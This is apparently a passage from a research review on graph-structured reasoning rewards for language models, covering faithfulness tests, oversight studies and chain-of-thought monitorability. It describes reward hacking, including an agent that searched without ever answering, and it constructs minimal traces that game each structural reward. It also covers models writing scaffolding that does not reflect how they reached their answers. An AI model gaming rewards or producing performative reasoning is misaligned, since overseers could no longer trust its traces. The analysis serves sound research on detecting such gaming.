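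In Qwen3-4B, patching the states for a reasoning step changed the answer as predicted 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put the states in an unrelated place. Editing the text of the same steps changed the answer as predicted 88.2% of the time. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps, especially on short chains, where the gap was 20 points. But patching probably understates it. Even when they patched the original fact in the prompt, which the answer certainly depends on, the answer changed only 83% of the time, so the limits of patching likely explain some of the gap.

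The patching score of their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 68.4% on chains of two facts to 29.7% on chains of six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. This complicates the idea that harder problems make models rely more on their steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) uses another method that leaves the text unchanged, making targeted changes to the model's parameters and measuring how its confidence in the answer shifts.

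### Consequences for structural rewards

A structural reward depends on the declared or inferred graph, so it can reward edges that are missing from the causal graph. The Graph Reasoning Paradigm gives the pens trace full marks for having a path to the answer. It would give the same marks if the model had reached 28 before writing step 1, because the declared parents would be the same.

A model is most likely to bypass its notes on easy problems, which is a concern for GoT-R1 because its main results come from GSM8K. Gemma tends to ignore edits on that benchmark, though a model trained to write graphs may not. Still, high accuracy on problems that a model can solve without its notes is weak evidence that it uses the graph. Models are less likely to bypass their notes on harder benchmarks such as AIME, but Qwen3-235B's results on CRUXEval show that a capable model may do so even on tasks that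 weaker models find hard.

In the executable graphs of Senatorov and colleagues, any change to a declared number carries through to the answer, which narrows the gap between the written graph and the steps the model relies on. The model could still work out the answer first and then choose operations that produce it.

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on inferred graphs by examining erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces. Of these steps, 79.6% had no path to the final answer, 14.4% had a path to a wrong answer, and 6.0% had a path to a correct one. In the last group, the error may have been harmless or the model may not have used the step, and the graph can't show which.

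Testing every edge during training would take a lot of computation. With 16 attempts per question and seven edges in each, as in the pens trace, even one edit per edge would require 112 extra continuations per question. Editing only a sample of steps at intervals, and tracking how often the answer changes to match, would take less. Qwen3-8B's training on AVeriTeC suggests that this rate and the structural score can improve independently, so designers would need to track them separately.

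## Does graph structure make reasoning easier for overseers to check?

A graph can help an overseer check an argument even if the graph doesn't match the model's computation. The overseer may be a person or a weaker model that monitors a stronger one. Experiments with people have mostly compared ways of displaying reasoning that a model has already written.

### Four displays of the same solutions

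*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested 125 undergraduates, who each checked ten solutions to GSM8K problems. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the step where it went wrong.

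Each student used one of four displays. One was plain text, and the other three were interactive and showed the solution as text, lines of pseudo-code, or a graph with quantities as nodes and operations as edges.

| Display | Correct judgments | Wrong step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
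| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, and the differences were statistically significant. The graph led plain text by 12 points in correct judgments, but other features of the display explain some of that lead. The interactive displays also put the problem beside the solution, summarised the problem's quantities and gave each variable its own colour, and most revealed one step at a time. Interactive text had these features too, and it accounts for 7 of the 12 points.

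The graph's remaining lead over interactive text is 5 points, or half a solution per student. None of the differences between the interactive displays was statistically significant. With only about 31 students per display, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of this size.

The differences in time are even less certain. Individual times varied widely, with standard deviations of around 40 seconds, and no pair of displays differed significantly. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall test for time, but it has the same statistic and p-value as their overall tests for the two accuracy measures, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors.

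Because nine in ten solutions were wrong, a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average with any display. Finding the wrong step is a better test, since rejecting everything doesn't help with it. Each student saw only one correct solution, though, so the experiment gives little information about how often students reject sound reasoning, which matters because an overseer who does that often isn't much use.

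The problems were also easy for undergraduates. The solutions had four to seven steps, about as many as the trace about pens, and a student could work out the answer and compare. Overseers need the most help when they can't work out the answer themselves.

### The same argument as text and as a graph

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems and matched the content of the two displays more closely. GPT-5.4 turned its explanation of an answer into a map of premises, conclusions, supports and objections. The researchers showed this map both as a graph and as text with headings and bullet points. The graph shortened the statements, showing the full wording on hover, and let people open and close its branches, so the comparison still partly measures the effects of shortening and interactivity.

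Each of the 204 participants answered 15 questions. For each question, they gave an answer, read the explanation, and could then change their answer. Five of the explanations argued for a wrong answer. About half the participants had verbal puzzles, such as tracking seven objects as people swap them, and the rest had visual puzzles about patterns of shapes.

On the verbal puzzles, people with the graph followed wrong explanations 14 percentage points less often than people with the text. They also replaced the wrong answer with the right one 13 points more often. On hard questions, these differences were 20 and 18 points. The graph had no clear benefit on easy questions, but each person saw only one easy question with a wrong explanation, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit.

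The graph may also have made people more suspicious of correct explanations. Four of the ten hard questions came with wrong explanations, so a 20-point drop in how often people followed them should have raised the share of good decisions by about 8 points. The share rose by 5.7 points, which wasn't quite significant. The shortfall implies that people rejected correct explanations about 4 points more often. People who enjoy effortful thinking showed both effects more strongly.

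On the visual puzzles, the graph led people to make good decisions 16.5 points less often and to reject correct explanations 19 points more often. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because people had to translate between the pictures and abstract statements about them while also following the graph. This seems plausible, and some participants asked for highlights on the pictures themselves.

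People found the graph less satisfying and more demanding on verbal puzzles, where it improved their decisions, and more satisfying and helpful on visual puzzles, where it made their decisions worse. An organisation that chose its oversight tools by user ratings could therefore easily choose the wrong display.

This is the best evidence that a graph can help people catch bad reasoning, but the bad reasoning came from having GPT-5.4 argue for randomly chosen wrong answers. A model that is honestly mistaken may make a more convincing case. The graphs were also limited in size, while a reasoning model's trace can run to hundreds of steps.

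### Long traces

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used real traces from DeepSeek-R1 in *ReTrace*. They first showed four experts three prototypes: a graph of linked nodes, a timeline, and a set of blocks that expand when clicked. One expert liked the graph's arrows, but the team dropped it because the links crossed in dense traces and readers had to search for the next step. The other two displays had an obvious reading order.

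In the main experiment, 18 people understood the reasoning more accurately with the timeline and the blocks than with raw text, and found the task took less effort. Both displays group the steps into phases, such as exploring a solution and verifying it, with summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither shows which steps depend on which. Good summaries and a clear order may therefore be enough to help people follow a trace, though the experiment mainly aimed to test comprehension rather than error-finding.

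ReasonDiag, the system in *When the Chain Breaks*, does keep the links between reasoning steps. It's built for traces of dozens to over a hundred steps. One view shows errors spreading along the trace as red arcs, and another groups steps into sections and draws lines from premises to conclusions. A program flags suspicious steps by checking facts with web searches and testing inferences with a logic solver.

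On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. When GPT-5 was simply asked to judge each sentence, it found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The graph caused about 44% of ReasonDiag's false alarms, because the program misjudged an early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it. A reader who follows the links back and checks the early step can dismiss such a batch together.

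Sixteen people tried the system on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. One trace of 97 steps illustrates how a graph can help. A mathematics student started at the answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction where the model had failed to borrow from the thousands. But the study had no control group using plain text, so the ratings don't show that people found more errors or found them faster with the graph. Several participants complained about dense links, and one said that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

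### Weaker models as overseers

A weaker model can do without a picture, but it needs a trace that includes everything it can't supply itself. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this with 84,396 traces from 12 open models, using questions from MATH, graduate-level science and the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

They took traces that had reached the right answer, cut them off at various points, and had two small models continue from there. A trace is more legible in this sense if a weak model can finish the problem from less of it. The score, called transfer utility, is

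U = (1/50) Σ a(x), for x = 2, 4, …, 100

where a(x) is the weak models' accuracy after reading the first x% of the steps. Suppose a weak model fails after steps 1, 2 or 3 of the pens trace but succeeds once step 4 has given it the 7 packs. It succeeds at four of seven stopping points, so the trace scores roughly 4/7, or 0.57.

Adding checks at the end of a solution can raise this score without making the solution any clearer. If the strong model added seven more, the weak model would succeed at 11 of 14 points and the score would rise to 0.79. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only the text before the answer first appeared. The new ranking of models agreed well with the old one (average correlation 0.84).

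The next table gives results for six of the models. Rank 1 means the shortest traces, the least backtracking or the highest transfer utility.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for little backtracking | Rank for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 3 | 12 |
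| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 1 | 7 |

More accurate models tended to have less useful traces, but the correlation was only −0.39, and Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the best for both accuracy and usefulness. Trace length correlated more strongly with transfer (0.68). The four models that backtracked least all ranked 7th or lower for transfer, but they also wrote the shortest traces, which may explain their low ranks.

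Roytburg and colleagues also tested checking directly, by having weak models judge whether complete traces were correct. Phi-3-Mini solved only 21% of the MATH problems by itself, but it judged other models' solutions well. Its balanced accuracy was 0.87 when the errors were planted and 0.79 when they were natural (guessing would score 0.5).

Phi-3-Mini's success at detecting wrong traces depended on which model had written them. On natural errors in MATH, it caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's wrong traces but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Across models, the correlation between transfer utility and Phi-3-Mini's F1 was 0.85 with planted errors and 0.81 with natural ones. On the LSAT, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.59, but the one for natural errors fell to almost zero after controlling for length. On science questions, Phi-3-Mini did little better than guessing and more transferable traces didn't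 help, probably because it lacked the facts it needed.

These are correlations across about a dozen models that differ in many other ways, so they don't show that making a model's traces more transferable would make them easier to monitor. None of the 12 models was trained to write graphs or rewarded for their shape.

### Drawing a graph and training for one

In the human studies, researchers changed how reasoning was displayed without changing the model's training. They drew graphs from finished solutions or prompted a model to map out an explanation. An overseer can do the same for any model with a readable trace, regardless of the rewards used to train it. So even strong evidence that graphs help readers would not show that structural rewards help them. To show that, researchers would have to display traces from before and after training with those rewards in the same way, and find that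 the later ones are easier to check.

Training could give overseers better graphs. If a model declares its own edges, readers avoid the errors that come from inferring them, although the declared premises may not be the ones the model used. Training could also produce smaller graphs with fewer crossing lines, which would address the main complaint about ReasonDiag. Whether it does depends on the reward. SARL, for example, gives its highest score to a graph in which every node links to every other, which is the hardest kind to read.

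When Li and colleagues prepared GoT-R1's training examples, they had a model strip "rhetorical padding" from each step, and the length penalty then pushed the trained model to write even less. This is mostly an improvement in the starfish example, where a reader can check "Calculate starfish arms: 7 * 5 = 35" at a glance, while the ordinary trace repeats the same sums several times.

But the graph also leaves out the model's doubt about whether a seastar is a starfish, so a reader sees only the decision to count it separately. That doesn't matter here, but it could when the wording is ambiguous and the model chooses the wrong reading.

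A model's stated doubts can help overseers find its errors. Another ReasonDiag user traced a wrong answer about baseball to a statistic that DeepSeek-R1 had introduced with "but I'm not sure" and later treated as fact. A node containing only the statistic would have hidden that doubt. Nodes can also leave out units. In the pens problem, "7 packs + 4 pounds = 11" is obviously wrong, but if the model writes only "7 + 4 = 11", the sum is correct and looks harmless.

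Shorter traces also tended to transfer less well to weaker models, which adds to this worry. GoT-R1's much shorter responses may be welcome to people but may also leave out intermediate steps that a weak monitor needs. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and length, but not how well people or weaker models could check the graphs. Ordinary reward models wouldn't correct the problem, because their scores had almost no relation to transfer utility when all 12 models in the transfer study had answered a question correctly.

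None of these studies has overseers check traces from the same model before and after structural training. A study that did would need to show overseers both sets of traces as text and as graphs, to separate the effects of training and display. It would also need a version of the model trained only to be brief, to separate the effects of structure and length.

The overseers should include people and weaker models, working on problems they can't easily solve themselves. About half the traces should be correct, so that the study also measures false alarms, and the errors in the rest should be ones the models made themselves. Choosing these errors fairly would be difficult because training may fix the easy mistakes. The ones that remain would then be harder to spot, which could make the trained model's traces look less legible than they are. Planting the same errors in both sets of traces would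 help, as long as the study also reported results for natural errors separately.

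## Can training on structure produce the form of reasoning without its substance?

A model can raise its structural score by reasoning better, but it is often easier to write much the same reasoning in a form that scores higher. One way to see how much easier is to work out the least a model would have to write to score well under each reward.

### The cheapest high-scoring traces

A model can easily declare extra edges without doing any more reasoning. In the pens trace, steps 2, 3 and 6 have no path to the answer. Suppose the model also lists step 3 as a parent of step 4, and step 6 as a parent of step 7. Every step now has a path to the answer, so the share of steps with one rises from 4/7 to 1. With equal weights, the total reward under the Graph Reasoning Paradigm rises from 0.82 to 1.00, although the steps' content hasn't changed. The edge 6→7 is defensible, but 3→4 isn't, because step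 4 counts packs and uses nothing from the abandoned attempt.

The model could also write much less. It could put the facts from the question in two "known" nodes and the answer, "28 pounds", in one "aggregate" node with both as parents. These three nodes would get full marks on all five structural rewards without showing a calculation. The reward would discourage this only if the model couldn't solve the problem without writing out the steps, because it would then get fewer answers right and earn less outcome reward.

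As the ablations showed, two of Liu and colleagues' structural rewards shortened the model's responses without lowering its accuracy. So the model did more than add edges to its old text. It may have dropped wasted steps, or it may have stopped writing down steps that it still carried out internally, and we can't tell which from accuracy and length.

GoT-R1 rewards branching and brevity, so the easiest way for a model to score well is to write a few short nodes with at least one branch, whether or not the problem needs one.

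SARL's score peaks once every kind of step has appeared next to every other kind, whatever the steps are about, so a model can maximize it without false edges. For example, a model could write "7 × 4 = 28", then "Wait, is that right?", then "The order is for 42 pens", and repeat all three lines twice. The nine steps would form three clusters, all linked to each other, and score 1.0. With four kinds of step, the model would have to vary the order to reach that score, because a strict cycle would form a ring and score only 0.43.

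In the example from Wang and colleagues described earlier, the untrained model spent 8 of its 11 steps on verification and got the answer wrong. After training, it used four kinds of steps, its score rose from 0.43 to 1.0, and it got the answer right in fewer tokens. The trained model's trace may well be better reasoned, but its score isn't enough to show that, because the repetitive trace about pens also got the highest possible score.

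High scores are harder to get from the Thinking Reward Model because it evaluates the text. The easiest way to score well is probably to write a clean derivation with no dead ends, which a model could do after settling on the answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward, the thinking score rose steadily throughout training, while under an outcome reward alone it soon levelled off. The steady rise could reflect better reasoning, or the model could have learned to write the kind of text that scores well.

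If the model already knows the answer, even an executable graph can contain none of the reasoning that leads to it. For the pens problem, the model could list the constants 42, 6, 4, 7, 28 and 0, then add 0 to 7 and 0 to 28, and the program would return 28. This graph would get the full 10 points under Senatorov and colleagues' rules, because it contains every value in the reference graph and the rules don't penalize unused nodes. They required the last node of each reference graph to be an operation, to exclude graphs that simply state the answer, but a graph ending in 28 + 0 also meets that requirement.

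### What happened without clipping

These traces show what the rewards permit but not what models learn to do. The best evidence about training with graph rewards comes from an ablation by Liu and colleagues, which kept their graph rewards but replaced stratified clipping with ordinary GRPO. All four versions in the table started from Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
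| Fine-tuning on graphs only | 81.60% | 75.00% | 40.00% |
| The same, then plain GRPO | 88.75% | 79.85% | 43.80% |
| The same, then graph rewards with clipping | 91.20% | 82.50% | 46.67% |
| The same, then graph rewards without clipping | 84.15% | 76.20% | 32.50% |

Without clipping, the graph rewards did worse than plain GRPO on all three benchmarks. On AIME, the model scored 7.5 points lower than it had before training with them.

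It makes sense that the hardest benchmark suffered most, because when every attempt at a question is wrong, only the structural scores distinguish them. Suppose four wrong attempts have structural scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If the program adds these scores to the outcome reward, ordinary GRPO gives the highest-scoring attempt an advantage of 1.73, as large as the only correct attempt in a group of four would get. With clipping, that attempt gets 0 and the others get −0.125 each. Even then, training makes the lower-scoring attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for all other responses, including the highest-scoring wrong one.

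This looks like reward hacking, but to confirm it, Liu and colleagues would also need to show that structural scores rose as accuracy fell. Accuracy on AIME also fell when they kept clipping but removed two of the graph rewards, so unstable training may explain some of the decline. The clearest case of hacking a graph reward is still Chen, Zhang and colleagues' search agent, which learned to keep searching without ever answering.

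### Checks that change nothing

Models can also learn the form of reasoning without any structural reward. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied what two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, did after reaching an answer to a maths problem. Both often checked the answer, but most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ's checks corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones.

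The models could do better when prompted. In 62 cases where a check had failed to fix a wrong answer, Chen and colleagues cut off the trace after that answer. They then had the model look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This fixed 43 of the 62. But they didn't compare it with a plain second attempt, and asking a model to explain a failure strongly hints that something went wrong. The newer MiniMax-M2 also checked itself more effectively, so the original result may not describe current models.

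A structural reward could reinforce empty checks like these. Under SARL, a check can add a link between two kinds of step. Under the Graph Reasoning Paradigm, a check counts as useful once the model lists it as a parent of the answer.

Good organisation doesn't prevent the problem either. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had learned to answer questions about charts by imitating step-by-step solutions. In one case, the model picked the correct line on a chart but read its value as 14% instead of 21%. It then wrote several verification steps that confirmed the 14% without rechecking the chart.

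### What the safeguards protect

Designers of structural rewards have several replies to the charge that models will game them. Each reply covers part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified clipping (Liu and colleagues) | Structure can't turn a right answer's advantage negative or a wrong answer's positive | Of two right answers, the one with more convenient edges gets the bonus |
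| Gating on the answer (Zhang and colleagues) | A wrong answer earns nothing | Any trace that ends in the right answer passes |
| Comparing only correct traces (Zhang and colleagues) | The scorer doesn't learn to prefer a tidy wrong answer to an untidy right one | The scorer gets no examples of tidy reasoning that led to a wrong answer |
| Small drift from the original model (Wang and colleagues) | The model keeps writing ordinary prose | The model may keep its empty habits, and small changes can still raise the score |

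The first three safeguards protect the answer, and none of them tests whether the trace contributed to it.

Stratified clipping and the gated reward are weakest on easy questions. When every attempt at a question is right, both leave only the form of the trace to reinforce, and under ordinary GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues use, even tiny differences in the thinking score can have a large effect on training. The pressure to improve the form of the trace is therefore strongest on the questions that a model is most likely to be able to answer without its written steps.

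Such questions aren't rare in training. To choose maths problems for reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B try each one four times and discarded those it never solved. Their sampling ratios imply that the model had solved 20% to 30% of the remaining problems on all four attempts.

SARL has no outcome reward, so its main evidence against gaming is that training barely changed the model, with KL divergence staying close to zero. This is good evidence against the crudest gaming, such as repeating three lines forever. But the structural score on AIME 2025 still rose by 179%, so a model can score far higher without changing much. Some of that rise may just reflect more responses finishing in time.

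The training was also short, at only about 50 updates, based on the 933 problems, batches of 256 and 15 passes through the data listed for the PPO version. The answer-key version drifted further in the same comparison, so the short run doesn't fully explain SARL's stability, but nobody knows what several hundred updates would do.

### Training that rewards the link to behaviour

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) warns that optimising a chain of thought directly can make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. It also says that supervising the process could make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

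*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) supports the more hopeful view. It trains models with an objective meant to make their traces more useful to a monitor. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the trained model's traces influenced its answers more, agreed with them more often, and more often described the strategy the finished program used. On safety tests, monitorability improved while the traces got shorter, and a reward for length alone produced no such gain.

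A model could most easily satisfy this objective by copying the answer into the trace, so the researchers removed the copies and measured again. The improvement hardly changed. Structural rewards need this kind of control too, but they differ from this objective because they depend on the trace's shape rather than on how the trace relates to the model's behaviour.

Another approach is to make the structure necessary for the task. In *InftyThink+* (2026), a model reasons in rounds, and a program uses the summary from each round to build the prompt for the next. If the model breaks the format, the program can't continue and the attempt fails, so the task reward already enforces the format. *InftyThink+* argues that a separate format reward could push the model towards "superficial template matching", though it presents this as a reason for its design, not as an experimental result. The argument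 applies equally well to rewards for well-formed graphs.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changes how the training algorithm updates the model but keeps the rewards the same. The change is meant to make information relevant to the answer pass through the written trace, so that the model can't get from the question to the answer without using the trace.

### Tests for performative scaffolding

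If structural training produces scaffolding that looks like reasoning but supports nothing, the structural score should rise while the trace's influence on the answer stays flat or falls. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a chain of thought and checking whether the final output changes, since a low rate of change could mean that the text is performative. For structural rewards, researchers would run such tests on the same model before and after training. Several versions would be useful:

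- **Edge test.** Change a declared parent and check whether its child changes. Suppose all seven original edges in the pens graph pass, but the added edges 3→4 and 6→7 fail. The share of edges that pass falls from 100% to 78%, while the structural reward rises from 0.82 to 1.00.
- **Content swap.** Keep every identifier and list of parents, but replace the text of the steps with text from another problem. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need that text.
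- **No-trace baseline.** Have the model answer without writing any steps. If it does nearly as well, high accuracy with a graph is little evidence that it uses the graph.
- **Necessity test.** Replace a step with one that contradicts it, then let the model continue. Chen and colleagues did this for ten questions and estimated how necessary each step was. The average was 0.41 out of 1 for the original traces and 0.88 after they removed dispensable steps.
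- **Audit of right answers.** Have a judge that played no part in training look for false steps in traces with correct answers.

These tests have the problems described earlier, such as models correcting the edits. Comparing results from before and after training reduces these problems only if training doesn't change the model's tendency to correct edits.

A program can also directly check steps that report facts. Sinha and colleagues reward a model for identifying the type of chart, rebuilding its data table and reasoning similarly to a reference solution. They then count the numbers in its reasoning that don't appear in the chart's true data. On EvoChart, a set of irregular real-world charts, 18% of the numbers were unsupported, compared with 26% for a model trained only by imitation. Here, a method that checks content against known data improved the substance of the reasoning.

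Their other evidence is less convincing. When they added the reward for resembling a reference solution, GPT-4o's rating of how checkable the traces were rose from 3.58 to 4.36 out of 5, while accuracy on EvoChart rose by less than 2 points. The rating measures whether a trace has separate steps with stated intermediate values, which is close to what the model is rewarded for. A model could get a higher rating by learning the format.

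### The structural reward with an editing test

The main evaluations of structural rewards don't test whether changing a reasoning step changes the answer. Liu and colleagues report accuracy and length. Wang and colleagues add structural scores and measures of how much the model changed, and Zhang and colleagues have a language model compare the quality of traces.

Senatorov and colleagues did run an editing test on a version of their method in which the model writes a graph and then gives its own answer. Training rewarded the model when its answer was correct and when it matched the result of running the graph. The researchers then replaced a node or an operation in the graph and asked for the answer again. The table shows how often the answer matched the graph both before and after the edit, averaged over four models.

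| Dataset | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| iGSM | 44.0% | 48.2% |
| MATH | 21.4% | 40.2% |
| ProofWriter | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| GSM8k+ | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On MATH, the share nearly doubled, which is evidence against the idea that training on graphs must make them decorative. But the extra reward for matching the graph may have caused the increase, since no version was trained without it. Part of the increase could also come from better agreement before the edit, which training rewarded directly. Even after training, the models passed at best about half the time.

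Results on GSM8k+, which alters the rules of arithmetic, look like a clear case of form without substance. Qwen3-4B's graphs produced the correct result under the new rules 44.3% of the time, but the answers it wrote below them were correct only 0.2% of the time and matched the original GSM8K answers 42.0% of the time. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model builds a good graph and then answers from memory.

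The model may instead read its own graph but calculate with ordinary arithmetic, which would explain the numbers just as well. Suppose the pens problem redefined a × b as 2a + b + 2 and left division alone. The program would compute 7 packs and then 7 × 4 = 20, while the model would write 28 from the same graph. Such a model would give the original answer whenever its graph was right, or about 44% of the time, which is close to the observed 42.0%.

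The editing test gives a score of zero in both cases, because it compares the model's answer only with the result under the new rules. Also computing each edited graph's result under ordinary arithmetic would distinguish the two explanations. For example, if an edit changed 7 × 4 to 7 × 5, a model that answered 35 would be using the graph but ignoring the new rules, while a model that still answered 28 would not be using the graph.
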